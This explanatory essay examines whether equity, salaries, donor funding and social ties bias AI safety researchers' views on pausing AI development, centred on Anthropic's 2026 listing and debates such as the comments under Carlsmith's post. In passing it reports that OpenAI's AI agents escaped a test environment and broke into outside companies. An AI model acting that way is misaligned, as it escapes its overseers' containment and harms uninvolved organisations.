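# Conflicts of interest in AI safety researchers' positions on pausing AI development

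## The dispute over pausing, and what counts as a conflict of interest

AI safety researchers study how to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, including human extinction. They disagree about whether companies should keep building more capable systems while that work is unfinished. Some want a pause in training more capable systems. Others think it is better to do safety research inside the frontier labs, the companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind that build the most capable models. The two sides disagree about risk, politics and timing, and now also about each other's motives. Pause advocates point out that lab researchers own shares in the companies that a pause would restrain. Lab researchers and their defenders reply that the advocates have their own donors, audiences and reputations to keep.

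The dispute intensified in the autumn of 2026. On November 19, the day Anthropic's shares began trading, more than 100 people gathered outside its San Francisco headquarters to demand a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more powerful AI by themselves. Nolan (2026), in *Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, reported that one of the protesters was Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had resigned from Anthropic in September over safety. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Nolan that many researchers he knows consider Anthropic "the most likely company to get everyone killed". An Anthropic spokesperson responded that the company wants a "race to the top on safety", in which a careful lab's commercial success forces its rivals to compete on safety too. This is also the usual argument for taking a safety job at a lab, since only a company at the frontier can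 set that example.

### Kinds of pause

Two people who oppose "a pause" may have different proposals in mind, and a researcher can have a lot of money at stake in one proposal and hardly any in another.

In a unilateral pause, one company stops by itself. OpenAI has done this briefly. In July 2026 it disclosed that its own AI agents had escaped a test environment and broken into at least two outside companies, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident forced it to pause model training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. A long unilateral pause would be riskier for the company because customers, staff and investors could move to a rival. This is the prisoner's dilemma in the headline, since everyone may be safer if all the labs slow down together, but a lab that slows down alone risks commercial defeat. In *Anthropic Files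 Its S-1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) concludes from the papers Anthropic filed before its listing that the company will accept embedded evaluators on its own but will slow down only if the whole industry does. He adds that its core business plan is recursive self-improvement, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to achieve this. A unilateral pause by Anthropic is therefore the most expensive proposal for an Anthropic researcher with shares, while an OpenAI researcher with shares would probably benefit from it.

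A coordinated pause stops all the labs at once, under an agreement or a law. The leading labs don't overtake one another, so most of the competitive loss disappears. Investors still lose the growth they expected from better models, which could be a heavy loss for a company whose share price rests largely on future growth. But the lab also saves the cost of training and can go on selling its existing models. How long a leader would keep its lead depends on whether the rules let weaker rivals catch up to the cap. A shareholder would more likely lose than gain, though it is hard to say by how much.

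Governments could also build the power to set the pace of AI development later, without stopping anything now. On June 4, 2026, Anthropic called for a globally coordinated pause mechanism. Axios reported that it was the first frontier lab to do so. That July, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, which asked the US government to back such an international framework. "Pacing" means deliberately setting the speed of frontier development. It is a weaker term than "pause", and a lab can support it without stopping any current training run.

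Suppose, for illustration, that a researcher owns $10 million of her employer's stock. A unilateral pause would halve the share price and cost her $5 million, while a coordinated pause would cut the price by a fifth and cost her $2 million. A pacing law with a one-in-ten chance of ever leading to that coordinated pause would cost her $200,000 in expectation. If she supports the pacing law and opposes the unilateral pause, her positions match her financial interest. They also match the prisoner's dilemma argument, which a researcher with no shares might find convincing, so they don't reveal her motives.

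### How labs pay their staff

A lab pays its researchers partly in salary and partly in equity (shares or share options in the lab). The salary gives researchers a reason to want their jobs to continue, though a pause that left safety teams in place might not threaten those jobs. Equity also gives them a reason to want the company to be worth more.

An option is a right to buy a share at a fixed price, called the exercise price, so its holder gains the difference if the market price is higher. Other awards promise the share itself. In either case, the employee usually has to wait for the award to vest, which means it becomes hers to keep even if she leaves. Technology companies commonly spread vesting over four years, with nothing vesting in the first year, and many grant new awards along the way so that employees always have some unvested equity. This gives them a reason to stay and to avoid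 getting fired. After equity vests, its owner still has a stake in the share price, even if she has left the company, so a former employee who campaigns for a pause may be putting her own savings at risk.

The strength of the financial tie also depends on the company. Google DeepMind's staff receive stock in Alphabet, which has large search and advertising businesses, so bad news for frontier AI affects only part of the stock's value. Anthropic has no comparable second business, so its staff's equity depends more on frontier AI.

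### The Anthropic listing

Staff at a private lab can sell shares only when the company allows it, and nobody outside knows from day to day what their holdings are worth. This changed for Anthropic when it listed on the Nasdaq in November 2026. The listing was the first initial public offering (IPO) by a major AI lab and raised more money than any previous IPO, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026).

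Anthropic set the price at $83 a share, above the $70 to $78 it had planned, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026). Private investors had valued the company at $965 billion in May. It sold 1.127 billion shares, including 147 million that the banks running the sale had an option to buy (Anthropic, 2026). The shares opened at $111.50 on November 19 and closed at $97.17, 17% above the offering price, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Surges In Market Debut After Biggest IPO On Record* (2026).

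News reports of the company's value that evening differ by almost half a trillion dollars. Bhuiyan (2026) gave $1.3 trillion in *Anthropic closes first day of public trading at $1.3tn valuation*, while Nolan gave $1.76 trillion. Both figures fit the closing price of $97.17, but with different share counts. MarketWatch's *The hidden catch in Anthropic's IPO* (2026) calculated from the prospectus that the company had about 13.4 billion shares outstanding after the sale, which gives $1.3 trillion. The higher figure fits a "fully diluted" count of about 18 billion, which adds shares that people could still obtain through options and similar rights. A good part of the gap is probably staff pay that has yet to turn into shares.

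The shares closed at $88.30 on the second day, according to MarketWatch. *Is Anthropic's IPO a boom or a bust?* (Terrats, 2026) describes a slide below the offering price by Thanksgiving and a rebound to a high of $123.20. On December 3 the shares closed at $121.04, which *Anthropic Is Riding High On Wall Street After its IPO* (International Business Times, 2026) put at 45.8% above the offering price.

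Anthropic's staff held about 1.8 billion options, with an average exercise price of $2.91, and more than 1.1 billion other awards, according to the company's filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, cited in *The millionaires and billionaires minted by Anthropic’s record IPO* (Cameron, 2026). At $83 a share, these were worth nearly $250 billion. *Anthropic’s IPO is set to make the average employee worth…* (Fore, 2026) divides a slightly lower estimate of $232 billion among 5,300 employees, which gives about $44 million each. Cameron also cites an outside estimate that up to 2,800 employees hold more than $10 million and that 600 early ones hold more than $100 million. If that is right, the median employee has closer to $10 million, and a few hundred early hires pull the average up.

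Staff could not shed their financial interest by selling all their stock at once. Under the lock-up, an agreement that bars insiders from selling for a time, employees other than the seven co-founders (who have pledged to give away 80% of their equity) could sell up to 10% of their stock on the first trading day, Fore reports, and can sell another 35% after the company publishes its results for 2026. MarketWatch reads the terms as releasing the rest in steps over the following year. More than half of a typical holding will therefore stay tied to the share price for some time, even if its owner would rather sell.

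A hypothetical researcher's 100,000 vested options, at the average exercise price, would have been worth about $8.0 million at the offering price and $11.8 million at the close on December 3. A 10% fall from that closing price would have cost her $1.2 million. Anyone who knew the size of her grant could have calculated that loss from figures in a newspaper.

### What a conflict of interest is

In everyday argument, "conflict of interest" is often just an accusation. The term has a more careful definition in medicine, where companies have long paid the doctors who test and prescribe their products. Steinbrook (2004), in *Medical Journals, the News Media and Conflict of Interest*, opened a talk to epidemiologists with a definition from the political philosopher Dennis Thompson. *Understanding Financial Conflicts of Interest* (Thompson, 1993) defines a conflict of interest as a situation in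 which a professional's judgement about a primary interest, such as a patient's health or a study's soundness, "tends to be unduly influenced" by a secondary one, such as money.

The primary interest is whatever the professional role exists to serve. Thompson stressed that the secondary interest is usually legitimate, and it may even be necessary, since doctors have to earn a living. It becomes a problem only when it gets more weight in a decision than it should. Prestige and promotion can also be secondary interests, but Thompson defended the usual focus on money because money is easier to measure and regulate.

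The US Institute of Medicine, which advised the government on health, adjusted the wording in its 2009 report *Conflict of Interest in Medical Research, Education, and Practice*. It defined a conflict of interest as circumstances that create a risk that a secondary interest will unduly influence professional judgements or actions regarding a primary interest. It replaced Thompson's "tends to" with "a risk", so a researcher known for her independence could no longer argue that she has no conflict because her judgement does not tend to bend. She has one anyway, because the risk comes from her circumstances. The Institute also added "actions", which matters for people whose judgement is sound but who fail to act on it.

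Under either definition, a conflict of interest describes a person's situation and does not imply that they did anything wrong. A judge who owns shares in a company has a conflict as soon as the company's case reaches her court. Thompson explained that the rules apply this early because outsiders often cannot tell which professionals let money sway them, not because most professionals are presumed to do so.

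Applying this to AI takes a further step, because what a lab researcher owes the public is less clear than what a doctor owes a patient. An employee who openly argues for her employer's interests is an advocate, and nobody relies on her for a neutral opinion. But safety researchers who comment on a pause mostly speak as experts on the danger, and legislators and readers rely on them to describe it accurately. That reliance is enough to make accuracy the primary interest and the shares a secondary one. The position of the company's directors is less clear. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which means it has a legal duty to weigh a public purpose alongside profit. In its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), Anthropic explains that it must balance its stockholders' financial interests against the interests of the people its conduct affects and against its stated purpose, the responsible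 development of AI. So its directors are supposed to give some weight to the share price, while a researcher telling a newspaper whether a pause would save lives is not. The company evidently sees the difference, since it describes the trustees who elect most of its board as "financially disinterested".

Conflicts also vary in severity. Thompson judged severity by how likely the secondary interest is to sway the decision and how much harm would follow if it did. The likelihood depends partly on the size of the interest and how much discretion the professional has. Lab researchers have large holdings, and they also have a lot of discretion because no experiment settles whether a pause would help. This leaves a lot of room for their interests to bias their judgement.

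### What a conflict of interest is not

Critics who find a conflict of interest often argue as if they had found something more. They might be making at least five other claims, none of which follows from the conflict alone.

Actual bias is a consistent error in one direction. A researcher's opinion is biased if it differs from the one an equally careful person with nothing at stake would have reached from the same evidence. A conflict of interest makes bias more likely, though many people with conflicts judge well and many without them judge badly. Bias can also enter long before anyone states an opinion. The Online Ethics Center's *Conflicts of Interest* lists choosing experiments, enrolling patients and reading instruments as places where a scientist with a financial stake may err without noticing. In AI safety, the equivalents would be choosing which dangerous abilities to test for and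 deciding when a test result counts as reassuring.

Motivated reasoning is one of the processes that produce bias. The psychologist Ziva Kunda set out the standard account in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (1990). She argued that people who want to reach a conclusion try to build a justification that would persuade a neutral observer, and accept the conclusion only if they succeed. Their wish influences which memories come to mind, which rules of inference seem apt, and which studies they examine closely. Because they have real arguments, they feel objective. They can't build such a justification when the evidence against the conclusion is overwhelming, but the evidence on pausing is not overwhelming either way. Bias can also arise without any wish. A researcher who hears one side at lunch every day may come to favour it without thinking about her shares.

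Lying is easier to distinguish from motivated reasoning, because a liar asserts what she believes to be false, while someone reasoning from a motive believes what she says. The Online Ethics Center suggests that unintentional bias can be the more serious threat, because people who have it do not know that their behaviour has changed.

Self-censorship distorts the public record without changing the researcher's judgement. She keeps quiet about a view because she expects to be penalised for voicing it. Everything she says may be true, but if ten colleagues at a lab favour a pause and eight never mention it, a reader who counts statements will badly underestimate support for a pause there.

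Selection can make researchers' views match their employers' without anyone changing their mind or being silenced. People who think a pause is unwise are more likely to apply to a lab, get an offer and stay. Those who come to support a pause may leave, as Coxon did, and each departure makes the remaining staff slightly more opposed on average. Employers also select. Fore reports that Anthropic tries to hire people who care more about the work than the money. That might weaken the influence of employees' shares on their views, but it also brings in people who already believe the work should continue.

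### Four invented researchers

In a hypothetical case, four safety researchers work at the same publicly traded lab. Each owns about $10 million of its stock, and none has signed an open call for a coordinated pause. A reporter writing about the call asks each of them why, and all four answer, "Safety research at the frontier is the most useful work I can do." The reporter records them as opposed.

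Hanna believes that governments could not enforce a pause and that training would move to less careful developers. She wrote out the best case against her view and a reply to it, asked a friend outside the industry to criticize the reply, and changed two of her premises as a result. She would have reached the same conclusion if she had owned no shares.

Piotr gives the same argument, nearly word for word. When he reads a proposal for enforcing a pause, he looks for a flaw and stops reading once he finds one. When he reads that enforcement is hopeless, he agrees and moves on. If he didn't own the shares, he would have noticed that several of those flaws can be fixed. He is entirely sincere, and would be hurt by the suggestion that money influenced him.

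Joan has thought for a year that a coordinated pause is the right policy. Her equity grant vests in the spring, and her manager rolls his eyes at petitions. She told the reporter truthfully that she thinks her work is useful, but she didn't mention any of this.

Farida came to oppose a pause as a student, before any AI lab knew of her, and she took her job at a lab because of that view. Her shares cannot have caused her opinion, because she received them later, but they may now make it harder for her to change her mind.

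All four have a conflict of interest under the Institute of Medicine's definition, but only Piotr has let it affect his judgement. A critic who tells the reporter that these people think what they are paid to think is right about Piotr and wrong about Hanna and Farida. He is also wrong about Joan, whose pay has kept her silent but hasn't changed her opinion. A colleague who vouches for their honesty doesn't show that their judgement is sound, because Piotr told the truth, as the others did, and his judgement was still affected.

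The reporter would have to know what each of them would think and say without the stock in order to sort them. Hanna and Farida would carry on as before, Piotr would change his mind, and Joan might sign. The reporter has only the missing signatures and the four identical replies, which don't show these differences.

Jerome Kassirer faced the medical version of this problem as editor of the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The journal had run an editorial whose authors judged diet pills less risky than staying obese, and one of them turned out to be a consultant to a company that made such a pill. In The Carlat Report's interview *Jerome P. Kassirer, M.D. on Conflict of Interest in Medicine*, he said that even when you know a speaker has a financial conflict, "you don't know how to interpret it".

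## The argument that lab pay turns safety researchers against a pause

Some critics think they do know how to interpret a lab researcher's financial conflict. In their view, it helps explain why safety researchers at frontier labs oppose a pause or support only weaker measures. Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A pause would reduce the value of a lab researcher's equity, salary or career.
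2. Stakes like these distort people's judgement when the evidence is ambiguous.
3. The evidence on whether to pause is ambiguous.
4. So lab researchers' opposition to a pause is partly a product of their stakes.

The conclusion is about lab researchers as a group, so it can be true of a staff that includes people like Hanna and Farida, as long as it also includes enough people like Piotr. But the three premises don't establish the conclusion, because selection alone could produce a staff that opposes a pause. The critic also has to show that money or career concerns changed some of these researchers' positions, or kept them from changing.

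### The 2026 break between Anthropic and its former allies

Critics rarely publish the whole argument. One participant in a November 2025 online debate about Anthropic's equity came close, writing that "even honorable humans tend to be vulnerable to rationalization amidst such ambiguity". He thought this was why society prefers to keep powerful people free of extreme conflicts of interest.

The accusation became more prominent a year later, when several of Anthropic's old allies turned against the company. Nolan reports that most of its early employees came from the AI safety community, and that the company counted that community among its closest allies for most of its five years. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, now says that Anthropic is "absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community".

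In October 2026, a federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had drafted for Congress leaked. The bill would have overridden so much state law that Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, doubted it was better than passing nothing. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the draft only put the company's existing proposals into legal language. He said the company's ideas about pacing were so new that it was still working out whether they could become law at all. Mowshowitz was not satisfied, and argued in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026) that offering Congress such a weak template was a very bad sign.

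Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, then listed nine complaints against the company, including its heavy spending on speeding up AI research and a revision of its safety policy that dropped its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop. Critics on the Effective Altruism Forum had earlier accused Anthropic, in *What could be more topical on the EAF*, of quietly removing a commitment to plan for pauses, and had urged its staff to reconsider working on more capable models.

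Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered Calvin at length. He conceded some mistakes but said that the company's sacrifices for safety "far outweigh" the list. His examples included its support for SB 53, California's law on frontier AI, when regulation was unpopular, and its strict safeguards against the use of its models for biological weapons. Mowshowitz agrees that such steps involved substantial sacrifices, though he thinks other considerations compelled Anthropic to act in several cases.

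On November 18, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a group of scientists, lawyers and technologists published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which accused the company of using "safety branding to court investors, employees, and the public" while racing to build self-improving AI. The signatories include the founder of the campaign group PauseAI, a co-founder of Anthropic's rival xAI, and Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy nonprofit. The nonprofit announced its support in *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026).

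Neither the statement nor Calvin's list mentions what safety researchers earn, but Nate Soares brought up money the next day. He is president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has warned about advanced AI for longer than any of the labs have existed. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, posted under his handle So8res (2026), he considered the lab leaders' excuse that they can build a dangerous technology more safely than their competitors. He asked whether it changes "the moral equation if you get paid billions of dollars along the way", and admitted that he was not confident about the right thing to do.

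Soares was writing about leaders, whose fortunes are far larger than a typical researcher's, and the other critics were writing about Anthropic's conduct. A company can chase profit while its safety researchers judge the danger soundly, so a list of Anthropic's failings doesn't establish that any of its researchers is biased. A critic still needs the premises about stakes and judgement to establish that.

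Not everyone with a large stake in Anthropic defends the company. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, was one of Anthropic's earliest investors and stood to make billions from its IPO. But he has worried in public that AI is advancing too fast for society to control, according to the New York Times profile excerpted in *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Matrice Jacobine, 2026).

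### What a pause would cost a safety researcher

The premise that a pause would cost researchers money is most convincing when one lab pauses alone. *Employee Incentives Make AGI Lab Pauses More Costly*, a post about that case, predicts weeks or months of stress inside the lab, a reorganisation, and perhaps dismissals. Angry employees could threaten to join a rival, as OpenAI's did when its board fired Sam Altman in 2023. The lab's leaders would foresee this, so they would have another reason not to pause. A reader added that labs should pay people mostly in money that keeps its value, because a share of future profits would be worth much less once the company stopped making its models more capable.

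However, the employees in this scenario are mainly those who train frontier models. A pause might help a safety researcher's career. Other readers suggested that a lab should prepare to move everyone to safety work by assigning each employee a "pause role" in advance. An experienced safety researcher would then have the skills that the whole company needed. She might lose money on her shares but gain a bigger team and more computing power. That depends on the lab still having enough revenue to pay for the work, which is more likely if its rivals have to pause too.

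Some critics of the labs believe money pushes researchers in the other direction. They say the companies talk about extinction to boost their stock, since a product that could kill everyone must be powerful enough to run a business. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, rejects this theory. He points out that many lab leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies. He also cites a survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics with no company affiliation, in which more than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad.

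This is good evidence that people at the labs are sincere about the danger, but it doesn't show whether their stakes influence their views on pausing. A shareholder might profit most if everyone believed that AI was enormously powerful and nobody stopped the company from building it. She could be right about the danger and sincere in her warnings, and still dismiss a pause too quickly.

### Why the ambiguity of the evidence matters

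Psychologists have run experiments on other professions to test whether having a stake in the outcome distorts judgement. If Kunda is right, this distortion requires some ambiguity, and there is plenty in the debate over pausing.

Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, told Rob Wiblin in an interview that he personally would want to stop if a model could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to. If nobody was sure what the model wanted, he thought the main question was what a pause would accomplish. Other companies might stop too and governments might act, or everyone might laugh at the company for being alarmist and keep racing. Karnofsky called this an inherently difficult political judgement and said he would ask his policy team, whose members presumably own shares as well.

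The argument assumes that the evidence about a pause is ambiguous, since motivated reasoning would have little influence if the evidence were overwhelming. A critic who thinks the case for a pause is overwhelming therefore needs a different explanation for the opposition, such as dishonesty or fear. But if the evidence is ambiguous, a careful person with no shares in a lab could also oppose a pause, and the critic should be less certain that a pause is right. The argument works best for someone who thinks the evidence favours a pause but can see how an intelligent person might disagree.

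### The exchange under Carlsmith's post

The most detailed public discussion of this conflict took place in November 2025, when the philosopher Joe Carlsmith announced in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025) that he was joining Anthropic to help write the document that describes how its model, Claude, should behave. He had spent almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker, where he wrote about how AI systems might seek power or deceive the people who train them.

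He raised several of the usual worries himself. A job at a lab could restrict what he said in public, so before accepting it he agreed with Anthropic that he would need approval only for writing about his own work there. The company could also be an echo chamber, and he thought people in general are "quite epistemically permeable", meaning they absorb the beliefs around them. As for money, he planned to arrange his life so that he could comfortably leave or see the equity lose its value. He recognised that some risk would remain.

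In the comments, Adam Scholl asked why Carlsmith felt comfortable taking equity at all. He argued that anyone whose job is to evaluate Claude's character should make sure they won't lose huge sums if they conclude that further training or release is unsafe. He thought this was one of the most basic precautions. Scholl would also have liked Carlsmith to sell the other AI-related stocks he had mentioned owning, but considered them a much smaller problem because employees have far more influence over the value of their own company.

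Carlsmith agreed that the conflict was real. If people with influence over a lab's decisions hold equity, they lose money whenever they choose safety over commercial success, and they could lose a lot if the lab drops out of the race. He said the equity might bias their beliefs, for example about the result of a safety evaluation, or they might see what is best for the world and still do what is best for their shares. Refusing equity would "go far" towards solving both problems, though an employee with only a salary might still avoid making trouble for fear of losing it.

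Even so, he decided to accept the equity for now, because it was too much money to turn down casually and he could give a lot of it away. He thought many people who shared his values should be glad, on the whole, that Anthropic's employees hadn't all refused their shares, though this depended on how much the employees gave and to whom. He also wanted some of the money for himself, so that he would be freer to change jobs or fund his own projects, and could help his family and perhaps have children. He promised to keep thinking about it and to give up the equity if he changed his mind. He wondered, too, whether labs should pay safety staff in cash.

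Carlsmith accepted the critics' description of the conflict and argued that the benefits were worth the risk. Whether he is right depends on how much the equity would distort his judgement, which neither he nor Scholl could measure, and on how much his judgement matters. A small bias that affected a decision about releasing a dangerous model could do more harm than a large donation could repair.

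Another Anthropic employee said his own equity barely affected his decisions. He said he often argued inside the company for things that would cost it money, and couldn't remember ever thinking about his shares when he did. He also said that if money influenced him much, he would have put more effort into reducing his taxes, and that he had found it easy to make a legally binding pledge to give half of his equity to charity. He admitted that having charitable money depend on Anthropic's success was a source of bias too. But he said he would want the company to succeed almost as much if he had no equity, because his colleagues held vastly more and much of theirs would go to causes like his own.

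He considered other pressures much stronger, such as having a stable, high-status job, liking to know what was going on, and not wanting to hurt people's feelings or say something wrong. He guessed that living in Berkeley or San Francisco affected a person's views on these questions at least ten times as much as owning equity did.

One reader objected that people aren't aware of everything that influences their decisions, so not noticing a bias is poor evidence that it isn't there. The employee agreed that this was a real risk and that outsiders were entitled to disbelieve him. He still thought his own opinion was justified, given what he knew about himself.

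The objection is strong. Piotr would also say, truthfully, that he never thinks about his shares. The point about taxes is somewhat better because it concerns what the employee does, but it mainly shows that he gives money little attention, and motivated reasoning doesn't require attention. His argument about colleagues' donations explains why giving up his own shares would change little, but it also points to a bigger reason for wanting Anthropic to do well. Still, he may be right that friends and status matter more than equity. Another participant agreed that they might, and concluded that researchers should both refuse the equity and plan how to resist their friends' influence.

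Carlsmith's other opinions make the accusation harder to apply to him. In the same post, he put the chance that this technology destroys humanity's future in the double digits. He wrote that neither Anthropic nor anyone else has an adequate plan for building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. He thought that in a wiser and better coordinated world, no current company would be allowed to try. He supports a global effort to prevent anyone from building superintelligence until researchers know far more about how to do it safely. Most people campaigning outside Anthropic's offices would agree with most of that, and he published it under his own name two weeks before he started work there.

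His case is limited evidence of the incentive's effect because he formed these views before he had any Anthropic equity. A critic might point out that he stopped short of the positions that would cost Anthropic most. He did not think the company should shut down by itself, although he said a time might come when it should drop out of the race. When a reader asked why he hadn't signed a public call to prohibit superintelligence, he replied that he was unsure about its demand for strong public support and might still sign. Several employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had already signed it. His position is consistent with both his financial interest and the arguments he had been making for years.

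### How much an opinion could cost its owner

The accusation often sounds as if researchers weigh up their shares before they speak. For most of them, that calculation would give a tiny number. Suppose, for illustration, that a safety researcher owns $3 million of her employer's stock and that a pause would cut its value by 30%. If she supports a pause in public, there is a one-in-a-million chance that her words bring it about. Her expected loss is the size of her holding, times the fall in its value, times the chance that she makes the difference:

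$3,000,000 × 0.30 × 0.000001 = $0.90

That is no more than the price of one cup of coffee over her whole career. She might even gain overall. If she values her own life at $10 million and thinks a pause would cut her risk of dying in an AI catastrophe by ten percentage points, the same one-in-a-million chance is worth $1 to her. Carlsmith makes a similar point in a footnote, arguing that delaying superintelligence by at least a few years would probably be better even for an entirely selfish person.

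The result is very different for people whose decisions matter more. The figures in this table are also invented.

| Person | Holding | Fall in value | Chance of making the difference | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety researcher who supports a pause in public | $3 million | 30% | 1 in 1,000,000 | $0.90 |
| Risk evaluator whose report could delay a new model | $3 million | 5% | 1 in 5 | $30,000 |
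| Executive who could persuade her company and its rivals to pause | $2 billion | 30% | 1 in 20 | $30 million |

The evaluator owns as much stock as the researcher, and a delayed model would lower the share price much less than a pause would. But her expected loss is more than 30,000 times as large, because the company might act on what she writes. This is why Scholl's question was a good one for Carlsmith, who was joining Anthropic to work on how its models behave. The executive has both great influence and a huge holding. The gain in her own safety would not offset her loss, since on the same assumptions about the value of her life, a one-in-twenty chance of bringing about the pause is worth only $50,000 to her. If she had promised to give away 80% of her stock, as Anthropic's founders have, her personal loss would fall to $6 million, although the pause would also leave her with less to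 give.

Unconscious bias, then, is the most obvious candidate for the accusation against ordinary staff, since it can't rest on calculated self-interest through the share price. The researcher would lose $900,000 if a pause happened, whoever caused it, so she has a strong reason to hope that pausing is a bad idea, even though what she says will almost certainly make no difference. Motivated reasoning begins with such a hope, and nothing in Kunda's account requires people to weight it by their chance of changing the outcome.

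If the researcher's opinion has almost no effect on whether there is a pause, that may even make her bias worse, because she loses almost nothing by being wrong. The economist Bryan Caplan has argued that voters hold mistaken beliefs for this reason, since a single vote almost never decides an election. An evaluator has more to lose by being honest, but she also knows that a mistake of hers could do real damage.

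Colleagues are another possible influence. According to a Washington Post report described in Slashdot's *Anthropic's Safety-Conscious Corporate Culture Still Envisions Superintelligent AI* (2026), Amodei leads his staff through essays, long memos and twice-monthly talks that employees jokingly call "Dario Vision Quests". An employee who hears a clever and likeable chief executive explain every two weeks why the company must stay at the frontier may come to agree with him regardless of her shares, either because of his personal influence or because his argument is good.

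Ivan Vendrov, who used to work at Anthropic, writes in *Anthropic are the Good Guys* (Vendrov, 2026) of "the fear-greed complex that paralyzed me at Anthropic three years ago". This is one person's memory, though the title of his essay suggests that he isn't out to attack the company. He is describing 2023, long before the listing, when Anthropic's shares were worth a small fraction of their present price. If he is right, the pressure doesn't depend on having tens of millions of dollars in a brokerage account.

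Promotion and dismissal are different, because an employee can be passed over or fired just for what she says, whether or not a pause follows. If the researcher has $1 million of unvested equity, and publicly supporting a pause adds one percentage point to her chance of losing her job before it vests, her expected loss is $10,000, about 11,000 times her loss through the share price. A sensible person might keep quiet to avoid that loss, and then, like Joan, she would have an unbiased opinion that nobody hears.

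### OpenAI's exit agreements

A company can use equity to control speech directly. In May 2024, the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or mention that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and later broke the agreement, could lose all their vested equity, which for many was worth millions of dollars.

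The threat was especially harsh because this equity had already vested. Departing employees who believed the money was theirs learned that they might lose it unless they agreed to stay silent. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance at OpenAI and left because he had lost confidence that it would act responsibly, refused to sign, even though he estimated that the equity made up about 85% of his family's net worth.

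The terms covered criticism of OpenAI, so a former employee could still have supported a pause in general. But her most useful contribution to the debate would probably have been an account of what she had seen inside the company, and she couldn't safely give an unflattering one. In the earlier example, the researcher risked 90 cents by speaking. If she had left OpenAI with $3 million of vested equity and thought there was a 1% chance that the company would take it away for criticising it, speaking would have cost her $30,000 in expectation. Because of the secrecy clause, readers also couldn't tell whether a former employee was silent because she had no criticism to make or because she had agreed not to make any.

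OpenAI backed down within days of the report. Altman said that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he was embarrassed by the clause. OpenAI told current and former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, whatever they had signed. It also removed the non-disparagement clause from its standard exit papers and released former employees from it, except where the company had also promised not to disparage them.

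A private lab could still use equity as a threat, because it controls when its staff can sell shares and could punish a critic by leaving her out of a sale. That summer, a group of US senators asked OpenAI to give up any power to penalise outspoken employees in this way. OpenAI repeated in its reply that it had never cancelled vested equity, but did not answer the question about sales. It had little reason to exclude anyone, since doing so would bring bad publicity. But without a clear answer, a former employee with most of her savings in OpenAI shares might have been reluctant to talk to a reporter.

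Anthropic had also included secret non-disparagement terms in some of its severance agreements. When this came out in July 2024, the company said it was removing them and would not enforce them against anyone with a safety concern. The usual defence of Anthropic is that severance pay is extra money that a departing employee can turn down, whereas OpenAI had threatened to take away what people already owned. That difference matters a great deal to the employee but less to the public, who don't hear the employee's criticism in either case.

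Unvested equity can have an effect without such a clause, because employees lose it when they leave. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic two months before his first shares would have vested, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). A colleague with the same doubts could have stayed until her shares vested, and for those two months she would have looked like someone with no doubts.

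## Ties through grants, donations, marriage and friendship

A safety researcher who has never worked at a lab has no unvested equity to lose and no manager there to displease, but her income may still depend on a lab's share price if the donors who fund her work own shares. She may also be married to someone at a lab, or have most of her friends there.

### From a lab's shares to a nonprofit's payroll

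A safety researcher's pay can come indirectly from shares in an AI lab. A founder, employee or investor donates shares, or the cash from selling them, to a nonprofit that pays the researcher. The donation often goes through a grantmaker, an organisation that chooses projects on behalf of donors. Suppose people whose wealth is in Anthropic stock provide 60% of a nonprofit's budget. If the share price halves and they halve their gifts, the nonprofit loses 30% of its budget and may have to dismiss staff who have never met anyone from Anthropic.

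Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is the biggest funder of AI safety outside the labs. Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, created it. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that Coefficient has directed more than $8 billion since 2014 to global health, animal welfare, AI safety and effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out where donations do the most good. Moskovitz made his fortune at Facebook, so a researcher on a Coefficient grant doesn't necessarily owe her present salary to an AI lab.

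According to the profile that Matrice Jacobine excerpted, the couple moved their stake in Anthropic into a nonprofit in early 2025 so that they would not profit personally, and their spokesman declined to name the nonprofit. The move removed their personal interest in the share price, but the nonprofit still has more to give away when the price rises, and the public can't tell who will receive the money.

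Lab wealth matters more for future grants. Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects AI fortunes to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI both go public. Stan argues that independent scrutiny of the labs is coming to depend on the labs' own valuations. Her example is Redwood Research, a nonprofit with a $36 million Coefficient grant, which OpenAI brought in after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Redwood already has its grant, which weakens the example, but donors are already acting on the money they expect. In July 2026 Coefficient raised its commitment to GiveWell, which recommends global health charities, to $1 billion. Pollard reports that it did so expecting much more funding for such work.

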